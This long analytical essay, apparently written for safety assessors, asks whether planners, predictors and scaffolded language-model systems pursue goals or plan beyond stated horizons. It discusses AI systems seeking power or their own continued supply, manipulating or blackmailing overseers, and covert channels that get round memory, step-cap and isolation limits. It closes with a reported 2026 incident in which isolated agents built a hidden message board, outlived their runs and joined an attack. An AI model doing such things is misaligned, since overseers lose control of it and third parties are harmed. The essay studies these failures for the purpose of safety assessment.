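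C(s) = Σ u<sub>i</sub>IC<sub>i</sub>(s) + Σ v<sub>j</sub>TC<sub>j</sub>(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers write and training never changes. For a robot, they might include damage, a low battery and the use of dangerous tools. The TC terms are critics, which learn to predict later intrinsic costs from the system's records. They serve as V in the Bellman equation. The configurator can direct the system towards a subgoal by setting the weights u and v.

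LeCun's system has an explicit goal, to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run, and he wants it to plan over several time scales, so he makes neither claim A nor claim C. His argument for safety is closer to claim B, that the system pursues no unassigned goal, because engineers set its objectives. According to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told a Paris audience that such systems would be "controllable and safe by design", whereas language models depend on fine-tuning. His company, AMI Labs, says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails".

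One advantage of the proposal is that engineers can read a cost they wrote themselves, which they can't do with a language model's weights. LeCun also insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to stop the system drifting towards bad behaviour. But the actor minimises the whole of C, and C can still change because the configurator sets its weights and training alters its critics. Suppose a plan lowers the cost of the task by 5 and raises the cost for dangerous tools by 3. If the weight on dangerous tools is 2, the plan raises C by 1 and the actor rejects it. If the configurator lowers the weight to 1, the plan lowers C by 2 and the actor accepts it, although nobody has changed the intrinsic cost itself.

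A guardrail that forbids certain states would be stronger than one that only penalizes them. But the planner would still be checking predicted states, so an error in the world model could let a forbidden state through.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that LeCun never explains how to write an intrinsic cost that would make an AI kind or controllable. Some of the terms LeCun suggests could do the opposite. If a low battery raises the intrinsic cost and the AI expects that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives the AI similar reasons to gain control.

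He also considers what a term for kindness might look like. Engineers could pay people to label videos according to whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot, train a model on the labels, and then freeze it inside the cost module. An AI that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin until they thanked it might score very well. Both the frozen model and the critic would be scoring a situation unlike anything in their training data.

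The problem behind this lurid example is common. A planner picks the plan with the highest score, which may be high partly because the scorer overrated it. Suppose a loop compares plans that are all equally good, and the scorer's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem 3.2 points better. Comparing more plans increases the overestimate even though the scorer hasn't changed. This is a good reason to test a scorer on the plans that a search selects, as well as on typical ones.

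Byrnes's prediction that the AI would try to escape human control also requires the AI to be capable enough to find a way. He is writing about future systems and thinks the problem may be solvable. A reply to him, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the objections.

By 2026, researchers had built much of the planning side. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead and in more abstract terms than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level planner also used less computing. When the three-level system planned at only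 one level but measured distance to the goal in the top level's more abstract terms, it succeeded in only 22% of trials. A three-level planner that divided up the task but described the maze in the same terms at every level succeeded only a little more than half as often as the full system, so the improvement depended on both dividing up the task and using more abstract terms at higher levels.

With three levels, the approach did badly at pushing the T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on recordings of real robots, but they only compared the planned movements with an expert's and did not run the plans on a robot.

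These planners are slow because each level starts with 25 to 800 action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces those rounds with a single pass through a trained proposer, followed by a choice among several proposals. LeCun had described a similar shortcut, in which a fast policy learns to copy the planner's results. An assessor who finds no search loop in a finished product should still ask whether a search produced its training data, as one did for AlphaZero's network.

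The systems in these studies score a plan mainly by how close its predicted outcome is to a goal that a person supplied, usually as an image. They have no intrinsic costs for pain or dangerous tools, and no configurator to set the weights. The studies are good evidence that connected world models can plan further than a single one, but they don't test whether LeCun's built-in objectives would make a system safe.

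### Adding look-ahead to language models

Systems built from language models usually divide the work differently. A planner breaks up the request, executors carry out the pieces with tools, and a memory holds the results. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large version, in which an orchestrator turns a request into a graph of subtasks and assigns them to agents that have their own instructions, tools and memory. One language model can fill all the roles, including those of world model and scorer, if the scaffold prompts it to predict what would happen next and then to judge which outcome is best.

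Wang, Wu and colleagues tested what look-ahead adds to such a system. Their agents answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a database, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers made sure a correct path existed, kept the model, scaffold and scoring the same, and changed only how the agent chose its next step.

They also identified traps, which are steps that look good immediately but lead somewhere poor, like retesting the known additive. FLARE is their own method. It simulates sequences three steps deep with a tree search, uses the results to revise the value of the first step, and replans after every step. These are their averages:

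| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than choosing one step at a time, which fits the proof that a wider search doesn't help if it drops sequences based on their immediate scores. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to take a correct first step, and all failed when forced into a trap.

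On one set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% across four models and two scaffolds. In one scaffold, the small model Llama 8B with FLARE did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o choosing one step at a time (58.1% and 58.2%). FLARE used about 21,000 tokens, or pieces of text, when a language model pruned the options at each step, and about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy without pruning.

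Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, and they prove that choosing the step with the best score can lose an unlimited amount of reward. The proof puts a huge reward behind whichever step has the lower score. This assumes that the scores don't already reflect later gains, as they would if the model had learned the values in the Bellman equation. Their results suggest that training can supply much of this foresight. In a simulated household, a basic agent succeeded at 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised that to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without the extra search. The models in the main comparison were also old by late 2026, and newer ones trained on long tasks may gain less from an added loop.

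Adding FLARE, like adding the battery assistant's three-experiment search, changes only the scaffold, so a safety case that describes only the model would not need to change.

### Adding subgoals

Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested agents with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agents most often failed by getting stuck midway and repeating actions that weren't working.

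In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of subgoals for each task and kept checking which ones it had completed. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1% without any training, although it did worse on one of the five sites.

In another, the researchers trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with an extra reward for progress:

r′ = r + α[P(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − P(s<sub>t</sub>)]

P is a learned estimate of how far the agent has got through its subgoals, and α sets how much this counts. If P rises from 0.33 to 0.66 and α is 1, the agent earns 0.33 before it finishes the task. Success rose from 6.4% to 43.0% over the whole of training, but learning from demonstrations had already brought the model to 30.9%, and the best rival method without this reward reached 35.1%. A fair estimate is therefore that the progress reward added about 8 percentage points.

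### Where goals come in

All these planners need a scorer, and the scorer contains a goal in the sense that matters for behaviour. If an engineer changes what it rates highly, the system will work towards something else, even though the world model and the loop stay the same. A developer who says that no component has a goal may only mean that no component is labelled as a goal.

Scorers can be easy to miss. A scaffold that reruns an agent until its code passes a set of tests uses the tests as a scorer, and one that has a model choose the best of five drafts uses that model as a scorer.

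Dividing up a task creates further goals that may not have been written down by anyone. In the DeepMind study, Gemini wrote the subgoals, and the researchers checked them against recorded runs. About a fifth of the runs that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40% of the successful runs had skipped at least one subgoal. The lists were a useful guide to progress, but they included some unnecessary subgoals and left out some necessary ones.

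This gives the battery assistant another way to hoard the test bench, even if its scorer works correctly. Suppose its planner writes "secure bench time for the ageing tests" into memory, and an executor that sees only this line starts making bookings. The lab then cancels the ageing tests, but the subgoal stays in memory until something removes it, so the executor keeps booking the bench. A designer can prevent this by storing each subgoal with its reason and deleting the subgoal when the reason no longer applies.

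People can at least read a subgoal written in words. In LeCun's kind of planner, a subgoal is a long list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues had to train separate decoders to turn such lists into pictures. Wang, Gooding and colleagues used written subgoals partly because nobody can explicitly check an agent's progress against a list of numbers.

### Marking up the system diagram

An assessor can find most of these mechanisms on a diagram of the system if it shows what the code actually does. The assessor draws every component and arrow, including arrows that pass through people, and then marks three things.

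A reviewer can find **loops** by following the arrows and marking every path that returns to its starting point. For each loop, the reviewer should note whether it passes through the real world or only through predictions, how many rounds the code allows, and how long one step can last. If a planner has several levels, the step to use is the longest one. In the version of LeCun's planner that *WARP-JEPA* speeds up, one step at the fourth level covers 40 steps in the environment.

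**Scorers.** The diagram marks every point where the system keeps some options and drops others. For each point, it shows which outcomes the scorer learned from and how much later they occurred. If a component learned to copy a planner, a dotted arrow connects the planner to that component, even if the planner is no longer part of the system.

The trace should include every store, meaning anything that survives from one pass to the next. Stores include the memory, files, calendars, job queues and any folder that two supposedly separate agents can both open. For each store, the trace should record who can add to it, and who deletes things from it and when.

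For the battery assistant with the three-experiment search, the notes might look like this:

| Mark | Where | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Loop through predictions | The scaffold feeds the predictor its own output | 3 rounds of 3 months each |
| Scorer | It rates the last predicted state | Learned from project results up to 12 months later |
| Loop through the world | Each test result starts a new pass | No limit on passes |
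| Store | The memory holds results and subgoals | Nobody deletes anything |

The horizons in the first two rows add up. The search reaches 9 months ahead and the scorer up to 12 months beyond that, so a choice today could depend on consequences up to 21 months away. Errors may make the real system's horizon much shorter, but nothing in the design ensures this, so the designer can't promise a horizon of thirty days. The other two rows mean the assistant could keep working towards an old subgoal indefinitely.

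If the scaffold prompts the predictor for the next step a successful project would take, the predictor's output already favours steps that lead to success. A diagram won't show this, because the prompt appears only as an arrow into a box labelled "predictor".

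## Checking whether a predictive model is being used as a planner

The battery lab could ask a language model to predict the next entry in an ordinary lab notebook, or in the notebook of a team that later found a good additive. Anyone who acts on the second prediction is using the model as a planner, even if its developer trained it only to predict text.

### Models of agents inside a predictor

Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers part of what the writer believes, wants and intends. He also claims that these inferences then shape the text the model produces, much as a person's intentions shape what they write.

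Andreas demonstrates both with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two contradict. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no labels showing who wrote them. Halfway through a new article, a probe (a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations) could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for the first type of author, its output matched that type 89% of the time.

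The network has no consistent beliefs about the encyclopedia's world, since the articles it writes contradict each other just as the originals did. But it can continue an article as any of the authors would.

Prompts can have a similar effect on the goals that a language model imitates. Andreas describes a test made of questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions.

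A predictor can represent a goal without pursuing it, just as a novelist can work out how a thief would get into a vault without wanting to rob it. So claim A, that no component pursues goals, may still be true of the predictor. But if the predictor writes a thief's plan, the plan works just as well for someone who does want to rob the vault.

### Planning by conditioning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as a condition, so the model predicts what would come next in a world where somebody had written that text. If the text mentions success, the ordinary rules of probability make actions that lead to success more likely in the prediction, which then serves as a plan.

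Suppose the lab's chemists run a routine test 90% of the time and try a new mixture 10% of the time. Routine tests lead to a good additive 1% of the time and new mixtures 50% of the time. If a project succeeded, the probability that it tried a new mixture is

P(new | success) = 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

An accurate predictor of what chemists do suggests a new mixture 10% of the time, but 85% of the time if the prompt adds that the project succeeded. The predictor doesn't need to prefer success for this to happen.

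The same rule applies at every step of a long project:

P(a | s, success) ∝ P(a | s) × P(success | s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible step, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the chance of eventual success after taking step a, and it plays the same role as the value of a situation in the Bellman equation. Success may come long after the step, so the horizon depends on the wording of the prompt. Asking for the notebook of a team whose cells passed this month's test gives a horizon of a month, and changing the condition to cells that still worked after ten years extends it to a decade. A designer who claims that the system cannot plan beyond a stated horizon (claim C) therefore has to control the prompts as well as the scaffold.

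Conditioning on success is milder than ordinary planning because it preserves some of the chemists' original habits. A planner that maximised the chance of success would choose the new mixture every time. If the chemists tried new mixtures only once in a thousand projects, conditioning on success would raise this to only 5%. But a developer can train the model on its successful suggestions, collect new ones and repeat. The figure rises to 71% after a second round and 99% after a third.

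Reinforcement learning can have much the same effect. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to the original predictor. Hubinger and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training with this penalty approaches a form of conditioning, in which the trained model chooses step a with probability

π(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of success, β = 1 gives the same 85% as before. A stronger penalty of β = 2 gives 44%, and a weaker one of β = 0.5 gives 99.6%. So when a developer describes a model as "a predictor with light fine-tuning", it could be anything from a fair copy of the chemists' habits to something very close to a planner. Real training also departs from the formula. For example, models trained by reward often settle on a few high-scoring answers and stop producing others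 that are just as good.

Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, was an early implementation of planning by conditioning. It learns from records in which each action follows a number giving the total reward still to come. To use it, someone enters a high number and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. Its designers illustrated this with random walks on a small network of points. The walks had no intended destination, but when given the highest possible reward, the model produced the shortest routes to the target. A predictor that learned from records of mediocre projects could therefore suggest a better project than any it had seen.

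Hubinger and colleagues point out that this method lets a user choose how much reward to ask for. A careful user could ask for a moderately good result, but if a careless user asks for far more reward than any record contains, it is hard to know what the model would do.

### Success on paper and unlikely requests

A prompt can only condition on what somebody might have observed or written, such as a report of success, and reports can be false. Suppose 88% of projects run routine tests, 10% try new mixtures and 2% make up their results. The first two kinds report success only when they have it, but 95% of the projects with made-up results report it. Among the projects that report success, the share that made it up is

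0.02 × 0.95 / (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.24

So almost a quarter of the predicted "successful" notebooks would come from teams that faked their data. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show. If a planner picks whichever action leads to the largest number of happy people on camera, it may pick one that only makes people look happy.

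They also worry about requests for work that no person could plausibly have done. The model has to predict who would have written it, and the most likely author may be another AI. Suppose an AI with its own goals writes one in every 1,000 research reports, and people write the rest. Half of the AI's reports are brilliant, compared with one in 10,000 of the people's. A brilliant report then has an 83% chance of coming from the AI, so a model that continues the report will mostly be predicting what that AI would write next.

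These figures are invented, and the argument only applies to a model that treats its prompt as evidence about the author, as Andreas's network did. But the argument describes how a system could acquire an unassigned goal that neither its designer nor the predictor has. Chat products often make the inference unnecessary by asking the model to continue a conversation in which one speaker is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider this highly unsafe for powerful predictors and would rather have them predict people.

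### How well language models plan

Conditioning a model on success is only useful if the model can predict which steps lead to success, and designers used to have good reason to doubt that it could. Andreas noted in 2022 that standard planning algorithms search many branches for as long as the problem requires, while a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but models at the time could only process a few thousand words at once.

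Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that language models failed at even simple planning problems. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues proposed using language models only to suggest plans. Separate programs would check each plan and send back any errors so the model could try again.

The results have since changed a lot. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, such as delivering packages by truck and moving passengers by lift. Each model received a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and the permitted actions, and had to write the whole plan without tools. A program then checked every plan. In a second version, the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, so that words like "drive"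 or "truck" gave no hints.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It doesn't use the meanings of names, so changing the names doesn't affect it.

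The problems were also much harder than those in earlier tests. In PlanBench, a widely used test from 2023, the block-stacking problems had at most 5 blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks, and some of their problems took more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps for operating a lift.

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem even with random names, so it may have remembered similar problems from its training. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with normal names, so memory can't explain most of its success. But its results were uneven. It solved 16 of 45 planetary rover problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Conventional programs are still much better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less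 computing power.

Some models now do very well on PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four of the benchmark's problem sets without help. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, averaged 77% alone and 92% inside a scaffold that used a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 also did much better with the scaffold, solving every problem in three of the four sets.

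Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. That conclusion fits their main test model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, better than it fits models that reason at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote 65,536 tokens of reasoning on a single problem, enough to try a route, find that it fails and try another.

But a high score doesn't prove that a model searches in this way. Corrêa and colleagues found that on block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This method takes little foresight, yet it can still reach a goal hundreds of steps away.

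"Language models can't plan" is therefore no longer a good argument for claim C. But the tests don't show how far a model could plan in the battery lab, because they provide a complete and correct set of rules, and nobody has one for batteries. An assessor would have to measure that in the lab and include any checking program, because the checker that Kambhampati proposed as a remedy for poor planning makes the whole system a better planner. Suppose a model's plans are valid 30% of the time and a checker rejects all the invalid ones. If the tries are independent, the model will produce a valid plan within ten tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>).

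Researchers are still combining the two approaches. *PDDLCoder* (2026), for example, has a language model write the formal description for a conventional planner. Even if the language model could not plan at all, that would not limit how far ahead the whole system plans.

### When a good answer is an agent

A person can ask a text predictor for a plan and get a program that makes and carries out its own plans. The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this with an imagined predictor that has all the limits a cautious designer could want. The model has no goals, remembers nothing between calls, and does the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought per call.

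A user asks a predictive model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it responds with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

That program is a simple agent whose goal is to get paperclips. The author thinks the model produced it because it was a good answer, not because the model had a goal of becoming an agent. The arithmetic of conditioning supports this, since asking for a "better" way means asking for a higher chance of success, which moves probability from common answers towards rarer and more powerful ones.

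The user in the story reads the program and doesn't run it. The author suggests that, if run, it might have crashed or placed many unwanted orders. With a capable enough model, it might have added a memory, coordinated its many copies and grown into something that killed everyone. The program as printed would have failed early, because it misspells the variable that holds each idea and calls the model by a file name that the model made up.

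The author concludes that the danger comes from optimisation, here meaning the ability to find extremely good answers, and that agents are just the usual way of using that ability. A dog is an agent, but that doesn't make it dangerous. The author accepted one reader's summary that "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Another reader called this clearly false under any reasonable definitions, because people have to think while carrying out a plan, not only while making it. The essay's author replied that the model in the story also produces its actions one at a time, and that thinking of a good next action is different from taking it. *Agents are dangerous*, a separate piece, puts more of the blame on agents, arguing that an agent with a general ability to search can optimise anything its world model covers and can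 also work to increase its own power.

The essay is right that a model without goals can write an agent, and anyone can now get a language model to do this by asking. So Claim A is no evidence that a model's answers are harmless. But the essay separates agency from optimisation too sharply. Suppose the battery lab asks for a plan of 40 experiments and the third one gives a surprising result. The rest of the written plan may be useless, while a loop that sends each result back to the same model will get a sensible fourth step. The system achieves much more with the loop, even though the model is no cleverer, so leaving the loop out is a real safety measure.

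An assessor can also use the essay to look for answers that would start activity that continues after the model has finished writing. Examples include programs that call a model, jobs that a computer repeats every night, and standing instructions to people, such as a contract that pays a supplier for every cell it tests. A rule against the model calling itself would miss most of these, and the author points out that the model could recommend using a different model.

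### Advice, routine approval and execution

What happens to a plan depends on who acts on it:

| Use | Claim B: no unassigned goal | Claim C: no planning beyond the stated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the plan and decides | The person can reject steps that serve something else, if they recognise them | The plan can reach any distance, but the person decides how much of it to carry out |
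| A person follows the plan routinely | Steps that serve something else usually go through | The plan's horizon becomes the system's horizon |
| A scaffold executes the plan | Only the permissions and automatic checks can stop such steps | The horizon depends on the prompt, the scorer and how long the loop runs |

A person who really does decide provides a check that the other two uses lack, but can also extend the system's planning. If a chemist asks what would happen after each of 50 different experiments and picks the best, the chemist has done the search that a scaffold would otherwise do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that someone could try many arguments on a predictor to find the one most likely to persuade people. Each prediction would cover only a few days, but together they could produce an extremely effective plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes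 turning the Scientist AI's predictions into designs for experiments, so even a predictor designed to have no goals could choose what a lab does next.

The difference between making decisions and routinely following the model's suggestions is easy to miss, because the software and the job title are the same in both cases. The share of steps that people change gives some indication. If a chemist changes 1% of the steps, and the changes are independent, a 30-step plan has a 74% chance of going unchanged (0.99<sup>30</sup>). If the chemist changes 20%, the chance is about 0.1%.

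A low rate of changes could also mean that the plans are good. To find out, the lab can slip in some plans with serious flaws. If the chemist approves 18 out of 20 flawed plans, the assessor should treat the chemist as part of the loop, like the technician who always carries out the top-rated step.

The third use has become common. One reader of the paperclip story predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button, and coding agents like Codex now run the code they write. In the program that runs such an agent, the prompt that mentions success may be a few lines away from the step that acts on the answer.

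An assessor can tell whether a model is being used as a predictor or a planner by checking its prompts and the record of what happened to each answer. The prompts should include those written into the scaffold, which users never see. For each prompt, the assessor can remove the words that mention a goal or a successful result, run both versions many times and compare the answers. If the share of new mixtures falls from 85% to 10%, those words were turning the predictor into a planner.

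This comparison covers only prompts that have already been written. Hubinger and colleagues point out that trying a new prompt costs far less than training a new model, so other people will probably try the prompts that a careful developer avoids. If the lab's staff can enter any prompt, one of them can ask for a ten-year plan the day after the assessment.

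## Checking whether limits on memory, time and contact hold

A lab that can't foresee every prompt can still restrict the system around the model. Designers commonly rely on four limits, and each can fail in ordinary operation, without an attack or an obvious mistake:

| Limit | What it rules out if it holds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between calls | A call using anything an earlier call worked out | The scaffold, a file or a person feeds earlier outputs back in |
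| A cap on steps | A single run continuing past the cap | Another run picks up the work, or a job started before the cap keeps going |
| A short list of permitted actions | Any effect that no listed action can have | A listed action can do more than its name suggests |
| No contact between copies | Copies sharing findings or dividing up work | Copies use the same service and can see what the others leave there |

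### Memory outside the component

The Scientist AI's predictor keeps nothing between queries, and a typical language model doesn't either. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. A component that keeps nothing between queries can therefore carry out a long plan if its outputs return as later inputs.

This takes very little storage. If each call can leave only one yes-or-no mark for later calls to read, there are two possible records after one call, four after two calls, and 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.1 quadrillion, after 50 calls. The next call could respond differently to each of them.

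Following a plan takes far fewer marks. If the battery assistant's model works out the same 40-experiment plan every time it reads the lab's question, it only needs a record of which experiment comes next. Six marks are enough, since they can number 64 steps. If the test bench displays a list of finished experiments, the model needs no marks. A model whose plan varies slightly each time would need the plan in writing, but that might fit on a page.

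Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task takes, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information lasts from one step or session to the next. These can vary independently, so a model that can read only a few pages at a time may still work on a task for months. For claim C, that the system cannot plan beyond a stated horizon, what the system stores matters more than what the model itself retains.

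Files are the easiest stores to find, though they include logs, code comments and file names. Summaries are easier to miss. When the record of a task gets too long for the model to read, many scaffolds have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, so the model is writing instructions for its own later calls. If a summary keeps "hold the test bench" but drops the reason, later calls may keep holding it. The lab can keep the full record and compare some summaries with it.

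Users can also carry information from one session to the next. A chemist who pastes yesterday's answer into today's question gives the system back information that the software deleted overnight. Shared workspaces, such as a calendar or a job queue, let one component's output become another's input even if the system diagram shows no arrow between them.

A lab can look for these routes without waiting for a model to find them. An engineer can put a random code word into one call, have the system write it everywhere it is allowed to write, and then search the inputs of later calls for the word. This test will find most ordinary routes, but not those that disguise the word.

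Limiting what a store can hold is often more realistic than removing it. If each call passes on only a battery's measured life, as a whole number of cycles below 1,000, that is at most about ten bits per call. The model also has little control over those bits, because they depend mostly on the battery.

### Step caps, permitted actions and separate copies

A cap on steps limits what a run does, but not how far ahead the model plans. The first step of a three-step run could be the start of a ten-year plan. Since a single step can take months, runs should also have a time limit.

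Most caps apply to a single run. If the battery assistant stops after 20 experiments but leaves its notes in memory, the next run can continue from the twenty-first. If ten copies share their notes, they can do 200 experiments between them without any copy exceeding its cap. Jobs and orders a run sets up can also continue after it stops. A cap meant to limit a project should therefore count all runs, all copies and everything they start.

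A short list of permitted actions can still allow many effects. "Run code" is one item, but it may allow nearly anything the computer can do. Even a much narrower-sounding action, such as "Send a job to the test bench", can pass on messages, because every job has a name. A name of 20 letters and digits can carry about 103 bits, enough for a short message to anyone who can read the queue. Searching a database also sends text to whoever runs the database.

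In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose keeping groups of AI agents in a controlled market with defined and monitored channels to the outside. The market is useful only because it affects the outside world, so every channel that makes it useful is also a possible leak. They call this the leakage problem. They suggest that people check important outputs, but concede that a capable system might produce more than people can check, or might manipulate the people checking.

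Separating copies prevents them from exchanging messages, but they may still coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. Copies of one model also tend to reason alike, so two copies given the same question may make compatible choices without any contact.

### A formal guarantee for a boxed agent

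*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theorem based on limits like these. It describes BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", an agent that maximises reward. Its designers therefore don't make claim A, that no component pursues goals. They argue that BoMAI would eventually have no ambitions outside its room.

The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. At step j, BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

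r<sub>j</sub> + r<sub>j+1</sub> + … + r<sub>m−1</sub>

where m is the number of steps in an episode. Later rewards count for nothing, so this is a hard limit of the kind that a discount factor can't provide. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards it cares about are settled. Gaining power outside would not earn it anything.

However, an agent acts on what it believes, and BoMAI has to learn how the world works. Two world models might fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number the operator typed, or it could be the number in the computer's memory, which someone might change after the door opens. An agent that believed the second model could try to trick the operator into arranging the change. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects does not guarantee safe behaviour. The same applies to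 an assessor's system diagram.

To fix this, they make BoMAI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If a model needs ℓ memory cells for this, its starting probability is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/10, a model that needs ten extra cells starts out ten billion times less likely. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra cells, while a model can track the room alone without updating the outside world until the door opens.

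The theorem calls a world model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused during the same episode. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the models BoMAI considers. This requires such a huge set of models that nobody could run the algorithm.
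- Any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from game-playing programs, whose memory use grew with the size of their environment, but it only shows that people can test the assumption.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The theorem also doesn't specify when "some episode onwards" begins. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about the episodes before the guarantee begins. Those arguments would be weaker for a system built on a language model, because the model would have learned a great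 deal about the outside world before the first episode.

BoMAI's guarantee comes from limiting which rewards count and keeping the room closed until they have all arrived. It doesn't depend on forgetting, since BoMAI learns from every past episode. The battery lab could copy this design only if a chemist rewarded each suggestion before the door opened, which would usually mean not waiting for the three-month ageing test.

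BoMAI could be unambitious and still give wrong answers. It earns reward for convincing the operator, who might leave the room with a bad plan. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the plan. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside the room. That works if the operator recognises the threat and can resist it.

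### The July 2026 message board

OpenAI relied on more ordinary limits in July 2026, when it tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a target program to obtain a hidden "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments and did not intend them to communicate. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

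METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events between 7 and 13 July. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had shared an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

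All the agents could install software through the same internal service, and the permission to install also let them create folders there. One agent, stuck on a task it judged impossible, started the board by putting a request for help in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The other limits failed in similarly simple ways. Resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, and agents seem to have started backing up their notes there. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. While it was active, this second agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR sampled, nine had received work from that agent, either directly or through others. Some agents also left scripts that posted information to the board after their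 runs had ended.

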